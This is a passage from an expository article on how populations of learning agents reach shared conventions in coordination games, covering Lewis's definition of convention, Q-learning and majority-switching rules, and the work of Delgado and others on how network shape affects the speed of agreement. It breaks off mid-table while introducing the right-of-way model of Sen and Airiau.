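# How learning agents come to share conventions in coordination games: the results of Delgado, Sen, Villatoro, Yu, and Lerer and Peysakhovich compared

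## Coordination games, conventions and learning agents

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one heading north and the other east. Either car can go first while the other waits, and both options work well as long as the drivers act on the same one. A *coordination game* is a situation like this, with several stable outcomes in which each player does best by matching, or fitting in with, what the other does. The outcome a population settles on, such as giving way to traffic from the right, is its *convention*. Money, the meanings of words and the side of the road people drive on are standard examples.

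Artificial intelligence researchers began studying conventions in the 1990s, when they were planning systems of many programs or robots that would have to work together without a central controller. They replaced the reasoning person of philosophy and economics with an *agent*, a program that acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour. Four lines of this research, led by Jordi Delgado, Sandip Sen, Daniel Villatoro and Chao Yu, follow populations of agents that start with random choices and either reach a shared convention or get stuck before they do. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich later studied how a newcomer can learn a group's existing convention. All five lines of research build on the same few ideas from game theory and machine learning.

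### Two games on the road

The simplest coordination game on the road is the choice of side. A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. The computer scientists Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, used 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch:

| | Other drives left | Other drives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
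| **Drive right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. If both drive on the left, a driver who switches to the right has their payoff fall from 1 to −1, so left-left is an equilibrium. Right-right is an equilibrium for the same reason. If the drivers choose different sides, either would gain 2 by switching, so those combinations are not equilibria.

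At the crossing the drivers have to do different things. Suppose that going first is worth 2, waiting for the other car to pass is worth 1, a standoff in which both wait is worth 0, and a near miss in which both brake hard costs 1:

| | Other goes | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are now the two cells in which one car goes and the other yields. If the yielding driver went instead, their payoff would fall from 1 to −1, and if the driver with priority yielded, theirs would fall from 2 to 0. Each would rather be the one who goes, but that conflict is small next to their common interest in avoiding the other two cells. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis illustrated this structure with a dropped telephone call. One person must call back while the other waits, and if both call or both wait, they stay cut off.

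Lewis also noticed that the difference between "do the same" and "do the opposite" depends on how one describes the actions. In the telephone case, "call back if you were the original caller" is a single rule that both people can follow, and it sends them to different actions. The crossing can be redescribed in the same way, by replacing "go" and "yield" with the rules "give way to the right" and "give way to the left". Two drivers who follow the same rule never clash, because exactly one of them has to give way. If each driver has priority half the time, each earns (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average. When one driver follows the right-hand rule and the other the left-hand rule, both wait in half of their meetings and both go in the other half, for an average of (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Described this way, the crossing is a matching game. This works only if drivers can see who is on whose right. Without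 some such cue, identical agents cannot determine which of them should go and which should yield.

### Why the payoffs do not decide

Nothing in either matrix favours one equilibrium over the other. A driver who thinks an oncoming car will keep right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average by driving on the right and 1 − 2*p* by driving on the left, so right is the better choice exactly when *p* is above one half. But the correct value of *p* depends on what the other driver expects, and the other driver faces the same problem. Reasoning about each other's reasoning gives neither driver grounds to prefer a side unless some expectation comes from outside.

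If both drivers choose a side by tossing a fair coin, each side of the road gives the same expected payoff, so the pair of coin tosses is also a Nash equilibrium. It is a poor one, because half of all meetings are mismatches and the average payoff is 0. At the crossing, the corresponding equilibrium has each driver go with probability one half and get an average payoff of 0.5, which is less than even the yielding driver gets under a settled rule.

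Baronchelli (2018), in *The emergence of consensus*, describes several ways a population might still settle on one option. Players may work out which equilibrium is best, if there is a best one. They may share a bias towards an option that stands out. Lewis reports that subjects of the economist Thomas Schelling, who could not communicate, often did much better than chance in this way. Where the options are equivalent and nothing stands out, interaction among learners can select one by chance, which is the process that simulations of learning agents model. Equal payoffs are still a standard test case. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a repeated matching game in which agents have twenty trials to coordinate. In one version every convention earns the same reward, and in others some conventions earn more than others.

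### What makes a regularity a convention

Lewis wanted to explain how people can share conventions, above all those of language, without ever having agreed on them. He argued that they rely on precedent. If two people met at a certain corner last week, each has some reason to expect the other there again, and so some reason to go. Each success adds another precedent, and it doesn't matter how the first one came about.

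His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity *R* in what members of a population do in a recurring situation. *R* is a convention if these conditions hold:

1. All members of the population follow *R*.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it too.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in much the same way.
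4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to *R*, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer general conformity to some rival regularity *R′*, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. Condition 5 makes conventions arbitrary, since another regularity could have served instead. Condition 4 is stronger than the requirement for a Nash equilibrium, because each person must also want the *others* to conform. Lewis gives the example of party guests who all dress alike but would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. None gains by dressing differently, so they are in equilibrium, but by his definition they have no convention.

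The economist H. Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention more briefly as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Learning programs fit this definition more easily than Lewis's, because a simple learner has no beliefs about what others know, and Lewis held that a child who conforms without reason is not a party to the convention. Some philosophers have also criticised the common-knowledge condition. According to *Convention for One*, later work kept the core idea of arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups, and much of it studies how groups reach those solutions through learning and cultural evolution. A population of programs can have a convention in this weaker sense.

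A norm that restrains self-interest differs from a coordination convention. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare their coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −3. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 against 1, or −2 against −3), so a habit of cooperating needs support from outside the game. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, lists disapproval, ostracism and loss of status among the usual supports. Coordination needs none of them, because failing to coordinate lowers the players' own payoffs.

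Real cases mix conventions and norms. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone point out in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* that people regard driving on the wrong side of the road as reckless and irresponsible, and the police fine drivers for it. Lewis thought the fines made no important difference, because nearly every driver would drive on the left if everyone else did, with or without police. Sen, Yu and many other computer scientists write "norm" where Lewis and Young would write "convention". In the coordination games these computer scientists study, an agent gains by conforming once the others do, so "convention" is more exact.

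### Learning from one's own encounters

An *independent learner* updates its behaviour from its own observations and rewards, with no shared controller. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), contrasted learners that ignore the other agents with joint-action learners, which try to estimate the value of combinations of actions and the strategies of their partners. An independent learner needs to know neither the payoff matrix nor that other agents exist. But according to *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent faces an environment that shifts as it learns, because all agents change their behaviour at once, and researchers often link such shifts to instability and failures of coordination.

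Whom the agent learns from also matters. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), an agent learns one policy from encounters with many members of the society, rather than from repeated encounters with the same opponent. Sen and his colleagues call this *social learning*.

A common learning rule in this field is Q-learning. For each action *a* the agent keeps a number *Q(a)*, its estimate of what that action earns. After it takes *a* and receives a reward *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards *r*:

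*Q(a)* ← *Q(a)* + α [*r* − *Q(a)*]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Let α be 0.25, the value in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), and let both estimates start at 0. A driver who chooses left and meets someone on the right receives −1, so the estimate for left becomes 0 + 0.25 × (−1 − 0) = −0.25. The estimate for right is still 0, so the driver tries the right next time.

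Now take four drivers, A to D, all with both estimates at 0. Each tosses a coin for its first choice. By chance A, B and C get right and D gets left. Leaving aside the occasional experiments, their next four meetings might go like this:

| Meeting | Actions | Reward to each | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | right, right | 1 | A: right 0.25; B: right 0.25 |
| A and C | right, right | 1 | A: right 0.44; C: right 0.25 |
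| A and D | right, left | −1 | A: right 0.08; D: left −0.25 |
| D and B | right, right | 1 | D: right 0.25; B: right 0.44 |

Both drivers receive the same penalty in the third meeting, but only D changes sides. A's two earlier good meetings keep its estimate for right above 0, so it stays on the right. D has no earlier successes to offset the penalty, so it switches. After one more meeting, D's own experience also favors right, and all four drivers now agree because of the outcomes of a few coin flips.

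The order of the meetings also matters. If A had met D first, both would have dropped to −0.25 and switched sides, A to the left and D to the right. In a group this small, the majority's side is more likely to prevail but not certain to. In a large population with random meetings, if a share *p* of drivers keep right, driving on the right earns 2*p* − 1 on average and driving on the left earns 1 − 2*p*. The advantage of driving on the right is therefore 0.4 when 60 percent of drivers keep right, 1 at 75 percent and 1.6 at 90 percent. Each driver who switches to the majority's side makes it more attractive to the rest, which Young calls positive feedback.

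While *p* stays steady, the estimate for right moves towards 2*p* − 1, so it is a crude forecast of what other drivers do. This is about as close as such an agent comes to having the expectations in Lewis's definition. Other learning rules rely on the same loop. Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's own rule, for example, an agent switches only if the other action has earned more in the plays it remembers.

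### Who meets whom

Agents may be able to meet only certain others, rather than anyone in the population at random. Researchers represent these limits as a network, in which each node is an agent and a link joins two agents who can meet. The *diameter* of a network is the number of links on the shortest path between the two nodes that are farthest apart.

In a *complete* network, every agent is linked to every other, so the diameter is 1. A *ring lattice* is a circle in which each agent is linked only to its nearest neighbours. With 100 agents and two neighbours on each side, news takes 25 steps to reach the far side of the circle. A *grid* arranges agents like the squares of a chessboard and links each one to those next to it. On a ten-by-ten grid, opposite corners are 18 steps apart. Because contacts on a ring or a grid are mostly local, agents in two distant regions can have quite different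 experiences before they affect each other.

The other two networks reproduce features of real social networks. A *small-world* network keeps the tight local clusters of a ring lattice but adds a few long-range links that sharply reduce its diameter. In a *scale-free* network, a few hubs have very many links and most nodes have few, as in a network of air routes. Distances are also short because most routes pass through a hub, but agents' positions are no longer similar, since a hub takes part in far more encounters than most agents if every link is used equally often.

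Network structure affects people as well as programs. Hawkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw a face, typed a name for it and earned a bonus only if their partner typed the same name. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone converged on a single name, while groups with local links tended to get stuck with different names in different regions of the network.

### Single encounters and games with a state

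Both matrices above describe a *stage game*, a single encounter in which the players move simultaneously and no state carries over to the next encounter. Agents may play it thousands of times and remember the results, but the game is the same each time. In a *Markov game*, the players act over many steps and their actions change a shared state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars.

The state changes what a learner has to estimate. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that the update gains one term, for the value of the situation to which the action leads. In a common form of Q-learning, with *s* for the present state and *s′* for the next one, it becomes

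*Q(s, a)* ← *Q(s, a)* + α [*r* + γ *V(s′)* − *Q(s, a)*]

where *V(s′)* is the highest estimate available in the next state and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Suppose that braking early costs a driver 0.1 but leads to a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.25 and an estimate that starts at 0, the update gives 0.25 × (−0.1 + 0.9) = 0.2. Without the extra term it would give −0.025, and the driver would learn not to brake. The terminology can mislead here. "Stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game, but Shoham and Tennenholtz use it for a stage game that randomly paired agents play over and over.

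In a game with a state, players can also adjust to each other as they go, which can make a convention less necessary. Hawkins and colleagues observe that pedestrians who meet on a pavement often adjust to each other on the spot, while drivers keep strictly to one side. They report a laboratory test in which pairs of players steered towards two rewards of different size and got nothing if both chose the same one. Some pairs committed to a target at the start, as in a stage game, while others could see each other move and change course. When the rewards were 1 and 2 cents, the players who could change course relied on moment-to-moment adjustment. When the rewards were 1 and 4 cents, being able to change course led to more stable conventions than early commitment did. So the need for a convention depends on the stakes as well as on how much the players can see.

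### Why let conventions emerge at run time

A designer could write the rule into every agent. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied this off-line approach for robots that share a floor. If every robot keeps to the right of its path, head-on collisions disappear without negotiation or a central controller. But good laws are usually harder to write than this. Their simplest complete law sends all robots along one winding route through every square of the grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the whole floor to reach a square next door. Familiar rules such as giving way to the right soon produce deadlock. If four robots arrive at a crossing from four sides, each has another on its right, so they all wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz found an efficient law for robots that can sense their neighbours, with one-way lanes and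 a first-come-first-served rule at junctions. They also proved that finding useful laws automatically is, in general, NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it.

There are also practical objections to fixed rules. Walker and Wooldridge, in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1995), granted that such rules are often simpler and may give the designer more control, but pointed out that the designers of an open system, which agents can join later, do not know all its characteristics beforehand. The agents' goals may also keep changing, and reprogramming every agent each time is expensive. And the more complex the system, the less likely its designers are to think of effective rules. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), added that rules that develop from the bottom up are typically more self-enforcing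 than rules imposed from above. For self-driving cars, *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) proposes environments in which driving agents develop road rules, as a more scalable alternative to coding the rules by hand.

Walker and Wooldridge also tested whether conventions emerge, using 100 agents that searched for food on a grid. Each agent started with one of four rules, assigned at random, for which agent to give way to (the one on its right, on its left, above or below). When agents switched to whichever rule they had seen most often in others, agreement reached only 75 percent, on average, after about 300 interactions. When they also passed on their memories of a rule that had done well, agreement rose to 99 percent. The lower figure is probably partly due to new agents with random rules continually replacing dead ones. Even so, the gap shows that the outcome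 can depend heavily on how agents use their experience.

A fixed law avoids the clashes that occur while a convention is emerging. Because these clashes continue until the population agrees, Shoham and Tennenholtz asked in 1997 how quickly conventions form, as well as whether they form at all. They proved that their switching rule eventually produces a convention in a certain class of games, and devoted most of the paper to speed.

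## Delgado: how the shape of a network sets the speed of agreement

Shoham and Tennenholtz measured how quickly agents agreed when any agent could meet any other. In most real populations, agents can meet only some of the others, so Kittock (1994), in *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions*, limited the agents' choice of partners to test the effect. Delgado (2002), in *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks*, objected that the regular networks in such studies look little like real ones. The Internet, where many software agents would operate, is scale-free. Delgado's agents agreed far sooner on scale-free networks than on a ring, and almost as soon as when any agent could meet any other.

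### The rule and its guarantee

Delgado's agents play the matching game from the road example, with 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. They use the switching rule that Shoham and Tennenholtz called *highest cumulative reward* and Delgado calls *highest current reward*, or HCR for short. One time step goes as follows:

1. The simulation picks an agent at random, then one of its neighbours, and the two play.
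2. Each of them adds up what each action has earned in the plays it remembers.
3. If the other action has the higher total, the agent switches to it for its next encounter. In a tie it keeps its present action.
4. Each stores the new play and drops the oldest one.

The agents use only their own actions and payoffs, and the rule doesn't refer to any specific action. Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrated the advantage with factory robots that must all use the same one of two attachment parts, both invented after the robots were built. The designer can't specify which part to use, but can program the robots to prefer whichever has given higher payoffs.

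In this game, HCR is the same as following the majority of one's recent partners. Meeting a right-hand driver adds 1 to the total for right if the agent was on the right, or takes 1 from the total for left if it was on the left. Either way, the difference between the totals moves by 1 in favour of right. Meeting a left-hand driver moves it by 1 the other way, so the side with the higher total is the side that more partners drove on.

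Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that for any small ε, there is a number of meetings after which the population has agreed with probability greater than 1 − ε. Once it has agreed, no agent leaves the convention, since every later meeting is a success. Their proof describes one lucky sequence of meetings that leads to agreement. Among three or more agents with two actions, some pair must share an action. In the lucky sequence, these two meet each other repeatedly until everyone else's memories have expired. One of the pair then meets each of the other agents in turn, returning to its partner after each meeting. An outsider using the other action fails and has no remembered success to offset the failure, so it switches. The agent from the pair remembers enough successes to keep its action. This sequence is extremely unlikely, but its probability is above zero, so something like it will happen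 in a long enough run.

The argument's upper bound on the waiting time grows exponentially, so it is not a useful estimate. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved a lower bound. An agent that starts on the losing side and never plays cannot change, so the population needs enough meetings for nearly every agent to have played at least once. With random pairs among *N* agents, that takes about ½*N* log *N* meetings, or roughly 230 for 100 agents. No rule based only on an agent's own history can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

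The convergence theorem does not strictly cover Delgado's networked agents, although Delgado cites it as a guarantee for them. It assumes that any two agents can meet and that memory length is at least roughly the number of agents. Delgado's agents meet only their neighbours and have a memory length of 1. They also remember their last plays however long they stay idle. A similar argument does work on a ring. A driver at the edge of a right-hand bloc can have two bad meetings in a row with a left-hand neighbour who has a good meeting in between. The driver then switches and the neighbour does not, and enough switches in the same direction lead to full agreement.

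### A memory of one play

A memory length of 1 sounds as if the agent reacts only to its latest encounter. But Delgado's agents add the payoff they have just received to the one in memory, decide what to do next, and only then discard the older play. So two plays count. Urbano, Balsa and colleagues (2009), in *Efficiency of the Emergence of Consensus in Complex Networks*, accordingly describe both Kittock's and Delgado's agents as having a memory of two. For a driver on the right who has just played, and for one who has just moved to the left, the possibilities include these:

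| Remembered play | Play just finished | Total for right | Total for left | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, +1 | right, +1 | 2 | 0 | right |
| right, +1 | right, −1 | 0 | 0 | right (tie) |
| right, −1 | right, −1 | −2 | 0 | left |
| right, −1 | left, −1 | −1 | −1 | left (tie) |

An agent that has just succeeded switches only after two failures in a row. The same is true of an agent that has just switched, as the last row shows. The exception is an agent's first play, when its memory is empty and a single failure is enough.

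This small amount of inertia is essential. If only the latest play counted, a right-hand driver and a left-hand driver who met would both fail and both switch, so the number of drivers on each side would never change and no convention could form. When both of the last two plays count, the majority grows. If 60 percent of a well-mixed population keep right, the chance that the next two meetings both fail is 0.4² = 0.16 for a driver on the right and 0.6² = 0.36 for a driver on the left. About 0.6 × 0.16 = 9.6 percent of the population would then move from right to left, while 0.4 × 0.36 = 14.4 percent would move the other way. In their simulations, Shoham and Tennenholtz also found that two plays were the minimum useful memory.

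Much longer memories hindered agreement, because old plays are a poor guide to what others do now. Shoham and Tennenholtz had 100 agents play 800 times in each of 4,000 trials. When agents kept full memories, 3,010 trials ended with more than 85 percent of them in agreement. When agents wiped their memories each time they switched actions, 3,298 trials did. Urbano and colleagues tried several memory lengths on different networks and found that agents agreed fastest when they remembered three plays.

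Delgado kept the memory length fixed, so the experiments can't show whether the best length depends on the network. It may well, since *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* reports that, in 432 runs with groups of 16 language-model agents, longer memory slowed the groups down on decentralised networks. On centralised networks, longer memory made them settle sooner, but into several camps instead of one.

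### Following the neighbours' majority

Delgado tested a second rule, a generalised version of the simple majority rule of Walker and Wooldridge. Their agents counted the choices they remembered seeing in others. Delgado's agents look at what all their neighbours are doing at that moment, which takes more information than HCR does. An agent with *k* neighbours, *k′* of them using the other action, switches with probability

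*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(2*k′*/*k* − 1)))

The number β sets how strictly agents follow the majority. All of Delgado's experiments use β = 10. At that value, an agent with ten neighbours switches actions with probability 0.98 if six of them use the other action, 0.5 if five do, and 0.02 if four do. With β = 1, the probability of switching when six neighbours use the other action would be only 0.6.

The published formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent. As printed, it would make agents least likely to switch when most of their neighbours disagree with them, which is the opposite of what Delgado describes in words. The error is harmless because the equation Delgado then derives is correct.

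That equation follows the share ρ of agents using one of the actions, say driving on the right. It rests on a *mean-field* assumption, borrowed from physics, that each agent's neighbourhood has the same mix of actions as the whole population. Let one unit of time be long enough for each agent to update once on average. Then the share changes at the rate

dρ/dt = (1 − ρ) *f*(ρ) − ρ *f*(1 − ρ)

where *f*(ρ) is the chance of switching for an agent that sees a share ρ of its neighbours on the other side. The first term counts left-hand drivers who move to the right, and the second counts right-hand drivers who move to the left. The equation becomes simpler in terms of *m* = 2ρ − 1, the lead of right over left, which runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right):

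d*m*/dt = tanh(β*m*) − *m*

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that has slope 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. When the lead is small, tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m*, so the lead changes at a rate of about (β − 1)*m*. Any lead shrinks to zero if β is below 1, leaving the population evenly split, but grows if β is above 1, so that whichever side is ahead at the start wins.

How complete the agreement becomes also depends on β. The lead stops growing where *m* = tanh(β*m*). At that point, 83 percent of the agents are on the same side for β = 1.2, 93 percent for β = 1.5, and 98 percent for β = 2. Delgado gives full agreement as the stable outcome whenever β is above 1. Strictly, some agents will always have switched by chance, but at β = 10 they make up only about two in a billion.

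The mean-field assumption holds exactly in a complete network, where everyone's neighbourhood is the whole population. It holds approximately in scale-free networks, whose links are largely random. It fails on a ring lattice, where an agent in the middle of a bloc of left-hand drivers sees only them, even if most of the population drives on the right. Delgado had to rely on simulation for the ring lattice.

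### Four networks and two rules

Delgado measured speed by T90%, the first time at which 90 percent of the agents use the same action. Time here means the number of steps, each with one pair of players under HCR or one updating agent under the majority rule. Every run began with agents choosing sides by a fair coin toss, and Delgado averaged 25 runs for each network and size. These were the networks for HCR:

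| Network | Construction | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | everyone linked to everyone | 1,000 to 50,000 |
| Ring lattice | each agent linked to its nearest neighbours on a circle, *K* = 12 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Small-world | the same ring with 10 percent of links rewired at random | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Scale-free | grown link by link, about 12 links per agent on average | 1,000 to 50,000 |

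The scale-free network starts from four isolated nodes. At each step the program adds two links with probability 0.4, rewires two links with probability 0.4, and otherwise adds a new node with two links. The probability that a node receives the far end of a link is proportional to its number of links plus one, so a node with eleven links is four times as likely to receive it as a node with two. Nodes with many links therefore tend to gain more and become hubs. Each time the number of links doubles, the number of nodes with that many links falls nearly sixfold, which is close to what researchers had measured on the Internet. For the majority rule, Delgado used up to 100,000 agents on some networks and added a scale-free network with less extreme hubs.

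The difference between the ring and the other networks was enormous. The approximate growth rates, with their values for 1,000 agents when constant factors are left out, were:

| Network | HCR | At *N* = 1,000 | Majority rule | At *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | *N*³ | 1,000,000,000 | *N*³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Small-world, scale-free, complete | *N* log *N* | about 6,900 | *N* | 1,000 |

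Actual running times also depend on the constants, so a ring of 1,000 agents may not take exactly 145,000 times as long under HCR. At these growth rates, going from 1,000 to 2,000 agents multiplies the time by 8 on a ring and by only about 2.2 on the other networks. Delgado conjectured the growth rates from the simulated curves. The ring was simulated at only five population sizes, probably because larger rings would have taken too long, but Delgado reports that Kittock had already observed the *N*³ growth in 1993.

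The linear growth under the majority rule does not contradict Shoham and Tennenholtz's lower limit of *N* log *N*, because their limit applies to rules that use only an agent's own history and concerns agreement among practically everyone. A population can reach 90 percent agreement before every agent has had a turn.

The mean-field equation also suggests that the growth is nearly, but not exactly, linear. Coin tosses give one side an initial lead of about 1/√*N*. At β = 10 this lead grows at rate 9, which adds a waiting time of about (log √*N*)/9 to a fixed time of roughly 1.3 units. The total rises only from about 1.7 updates per agent with 1,000 agents to about 1.9 with 100,000. Such a small rise could easily go unnoticed in an average over 25 runs.

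Within the fast group, the scale-free network was almost as quick as the complete one, and the small-world network was slower than both. The scale-free network is appealing in practice because it needs far fewer links. With 1,000 agents, a complete network has 499,500 links, while a scale-free network with 12 links per agent has 6,000. Urbano and colleagues repeated this comparison with 100 to 1,000 agents and also found the scale-free and complete networks about equally fast, though they wanted to test larger populations before drawing a firm conclusion.

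T90% leaves room for a *subconvention*, a convention that part of the population holds while the majority holds a different one. Up to a tenth of the agents could still hold a subconvention at T90%. Villatoro later found scale-free networks that fail to reach full agreement, which at first sight contradicts Delgado's result.

Delgado says that all the networks except the complete one have the same average number of links per agent, about 12, but this may be wrong for two of them. Delgado defines the ring lattice as linking each agent to the *K* nearest agents on *each* side. With *K* = 12 that makes 24 links, and Urbano and colleagues also give the number as 2*K*. The small-world network starts from the same ring, so it would have 24 as well. It may be the definition that is wrong, and Delgado's program may have used 12 links in all. If the definition is right, the ring and the small-world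 network had twice as many links as the scale-free one and were still slower. That would make the exact differences in speed between networks unreliable, but it can't explain why the ring was slower, because extra links shorten a ring's diameter (from 84 to 42 with 1,000 agents) and so would have helped it.

### Is it the diameter?

Kittock had conjectured that the speed of agreement depends on a network's diameter, and Delgado took the new results as support. The diameter grows in proportion to *N* in a ring lattice, but only as the logarithm of *N* in small-world and scale-free networks.

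To test the idea, Delgado took a ring lattice of 10,000 agents and rewired a growing share of its links at random, from 5 to 90 percent. T90% fell steadily under both rules as the network became more random. There was no distinct change in the small-world range, where the network is still highly *clustered*, meaning that an agent's neighbours tend to be linked to each other. Delgado concluded that clustering makes no difference and that randomness speeds up agreement because it shortens the diameter.

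The test can't fully separate the effect of diameter from that of clustering. Rewiring reduces clustering as well as distances, and the first few shortcuts cause most of the drop in distances on a ring. After that, distances change slowly while clustering keeps falling, so the continued drop in T90% could be due as much to the loss of clustering as to the smaller diameter. Diameter also doesn't explain why complete networks, where it stays at 1, show the same *N* log *N* growth as networks where it increases. Delgado acknowledged that the exact link between diameter and time still needed a proof.

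Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues explain what happens on a ring, using a related model, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*. Their agents have to agree on a name for an object. In each encounter, a speaker utters one of the names it knows. If the hearer knows it too, both forget all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. On a ring, small blocs with a common name soon form. Agents inside a bloc always understand each other, so changes happen only at the boundaries between blocs. These boundaries stay a few agents wide and move left or right at random. When two boundaries meet, the bloc between them disappears.

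A boundary that wanders randomly needs about four times as many moves to get twice as far, so crossing a ring of *N* agents takes on the order of *N*² moves. Only about one encounter in *N* takes place at any given boundary, so the total is on the order of *N*² × *N* = *N*³ encounters. Baronchelli and colleagues calculated a coefficient of 0.221 for how fast a boundary should spread from its starting point, and their simulations gave 0.224.

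The same reasoning probably applies to HCR, since a driver surrounded by others on the same side has no failures and never switches. It also makes Kittock's conjecture more exact, at least on lattices. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the time to reach agreement grows as *N*² on a two-dimensional grid, whose diameter grows as √*N*. So on both the ring and the grid, the time is proportional to *N* times the square of the diameter.

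The update rule can also affect how quickly agents agree. Urbano and colleagues gave each agent a strength as well as an action. When two agents with different actions meet, the weaker one copies the stronger one's action and strength. When their actions match, strength increases, so popular actions come to be held by strong agents. Agreement came 25 to 37 percent sooner than under HCR on complete and scale-free networks, and up to 80 percent sooner on small-world networks. On ring lattices with more than 500 agents, the gap was too large to fit on their graph. A small diameter still sped up agreement under the new rule, but much of the ring's slowness evidently comes from HCR itself.

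The effect of a network's shape also depends on the game. *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game (2002)* proves two other conjectures of Kittock, about how long a population takes to reach universal cooperation. The players keep an action that has just gone well and change one that has gone badly, which amounts to HCR with only the latest play counted. The time to reach cooperation grows exponentially with the size of the population on a complete network but only polynomially on a ring, even though the complete network is the fastest for choosing a side of the road.

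### When one convention is better

All of these coordination experiments use two equally good options. In 2005, Pujol, Delgado and colleagues, in *The Role of Clustering on the Emergence of Efficient Social Conventions*, let one option pay more. Two agents who both choose A earn α each, two who choose B earn 1, and a mismatch still costs each of them 1. The population had 1,000 agents with about ten neighbours each, and the agents used HCR with a memory as long as their average number of neighbours. The researchers varied the share of agents who started on B and ran each setting 20 times. With α = 1, whichever option started with the majority won on every network, apart from some mixed results near an even split. With α above 1, B needed a larger initial share to win, and how much larger depended on the network:

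| Network | Clustering | Share B needs if α = 1.5 | Share B needs if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 0.04 | about 55% | about 60% |
| Small-world | 0.49 | about 70% | about 85% |
| Ring lattice | 0.67 | about 90% | 90–95% |

Clustering here is the probability that two neighbours of the same agent are linked to each other. The scale-free figures are close to those expected if agents met at random. In that case, if a share *q* of agents plays A, an agent earns α*q* − (1 − *q*) on average with A and 1 − 2*q* with B, so A is the better choice when *q* is above 2/(α + 3). For α = 2 that threshold is 40 percent, so B wins if more than 60 percent of agents start with it.

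In a clustered network, a small group that plays A can do well long before A is common, because its members mostly meet each other. Agents at the edge of the group then find that A gives a higher payoff and switch to it. On the small-world network, a minority of about 15 percent was enough to spread the better convention to everyone. Pujol and colleagues concluded that clustered populations adopt better conventions more readily, while unclustered ones tend to keep the majority's existing convention. They included clustering in a mean-field equation by assuming that it reduces the number of opponents an agent meets. For α = 2, the equation predicts thresholds of 61 percent on the scale-free network and 83 percent on the small-world one, close to the simulation results. For the ring, it predicts that A always wins, which is nearly what happened in the simulations.

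Unequal payoffs also changed how the networks ranked by speed. With equal payoffs the ring was by far the slowest, as in the 2002 experiments, but with α = 2 it was faster than the small-world network, despite having a much larger diameter. The boundaries between blocs probably no longer move at random, because agents near them have a reason to switch to A. The scale-free network remained the fastest, but it settled on the worse convention unless A started with about 40 percent of the agents.

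Clustering protects the better convention, A, less well when agents imitate each other. In another experiment, any encounter involving a B-player had a fixed probability of leaving both agents on B, regardless of HCR. At a probability of 0.1 and α = 2, clustered populations still reached A from any starting point. At 0.4, they always ended up with B, while the scale-free population kept A if fewer than a quarter of its agents had started on B.

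Real social networks often combine hubs and high clustering, which occur separately in these models. Pujol and colleagues cite collaboration networks among actors, mathematicians and neuroscientists that have hubs and clustering of 0.59 to 0.79, compared with 0.04 in the simulated scale-free network. A population connected this way might agree as quickly as one on the scale-free network and be as open to a better convention as one on the ring, but neither set of experiments included such a network.

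## Sen and Airiau: learning rules of the road from random encounters

An agent that follows Delgado's switching rule has one current action and uses it with everyone it meets. This works for choosing a side of the road, but not for deciding who goes first at a crossing, where the same driver must sometimes go and sometimes yield. Sen and Airiau, then both at the University of Tulsa, proposed a model in which agents can learn right-of-way rules like this. Their agents use general-purpose learning algorithms instead of a purpose-built switching rule, and learn from private encounters with partners they cannot recognise.

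### Two roles and two policies

One encounter in the model goes as follows:

1. The simulation pairs a driver with another at random.
2. It makes one of them the row player and the other the column player, also at random.
3. Both choose an action at the same moment.
4. A driver who learns from the encounter updates only the policy for the role it has just played.

Only the drivers in an encounter see what happened. Drivers can't tell their partners apart, so they can't keep a separate policy for each partner, but they do keep one for each role.

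The roles are what make a crossing rule possible. If car A has car B on its left, then B has A on its right, so every meeting at a crossing puts one driver in each position. The row player is the driver with a car on the left, and the column player is the driver with a car on the right. With two actions in each role, a driver can end up with any of four policies:

| Policy | When a car is on the left | When a car is on the right |
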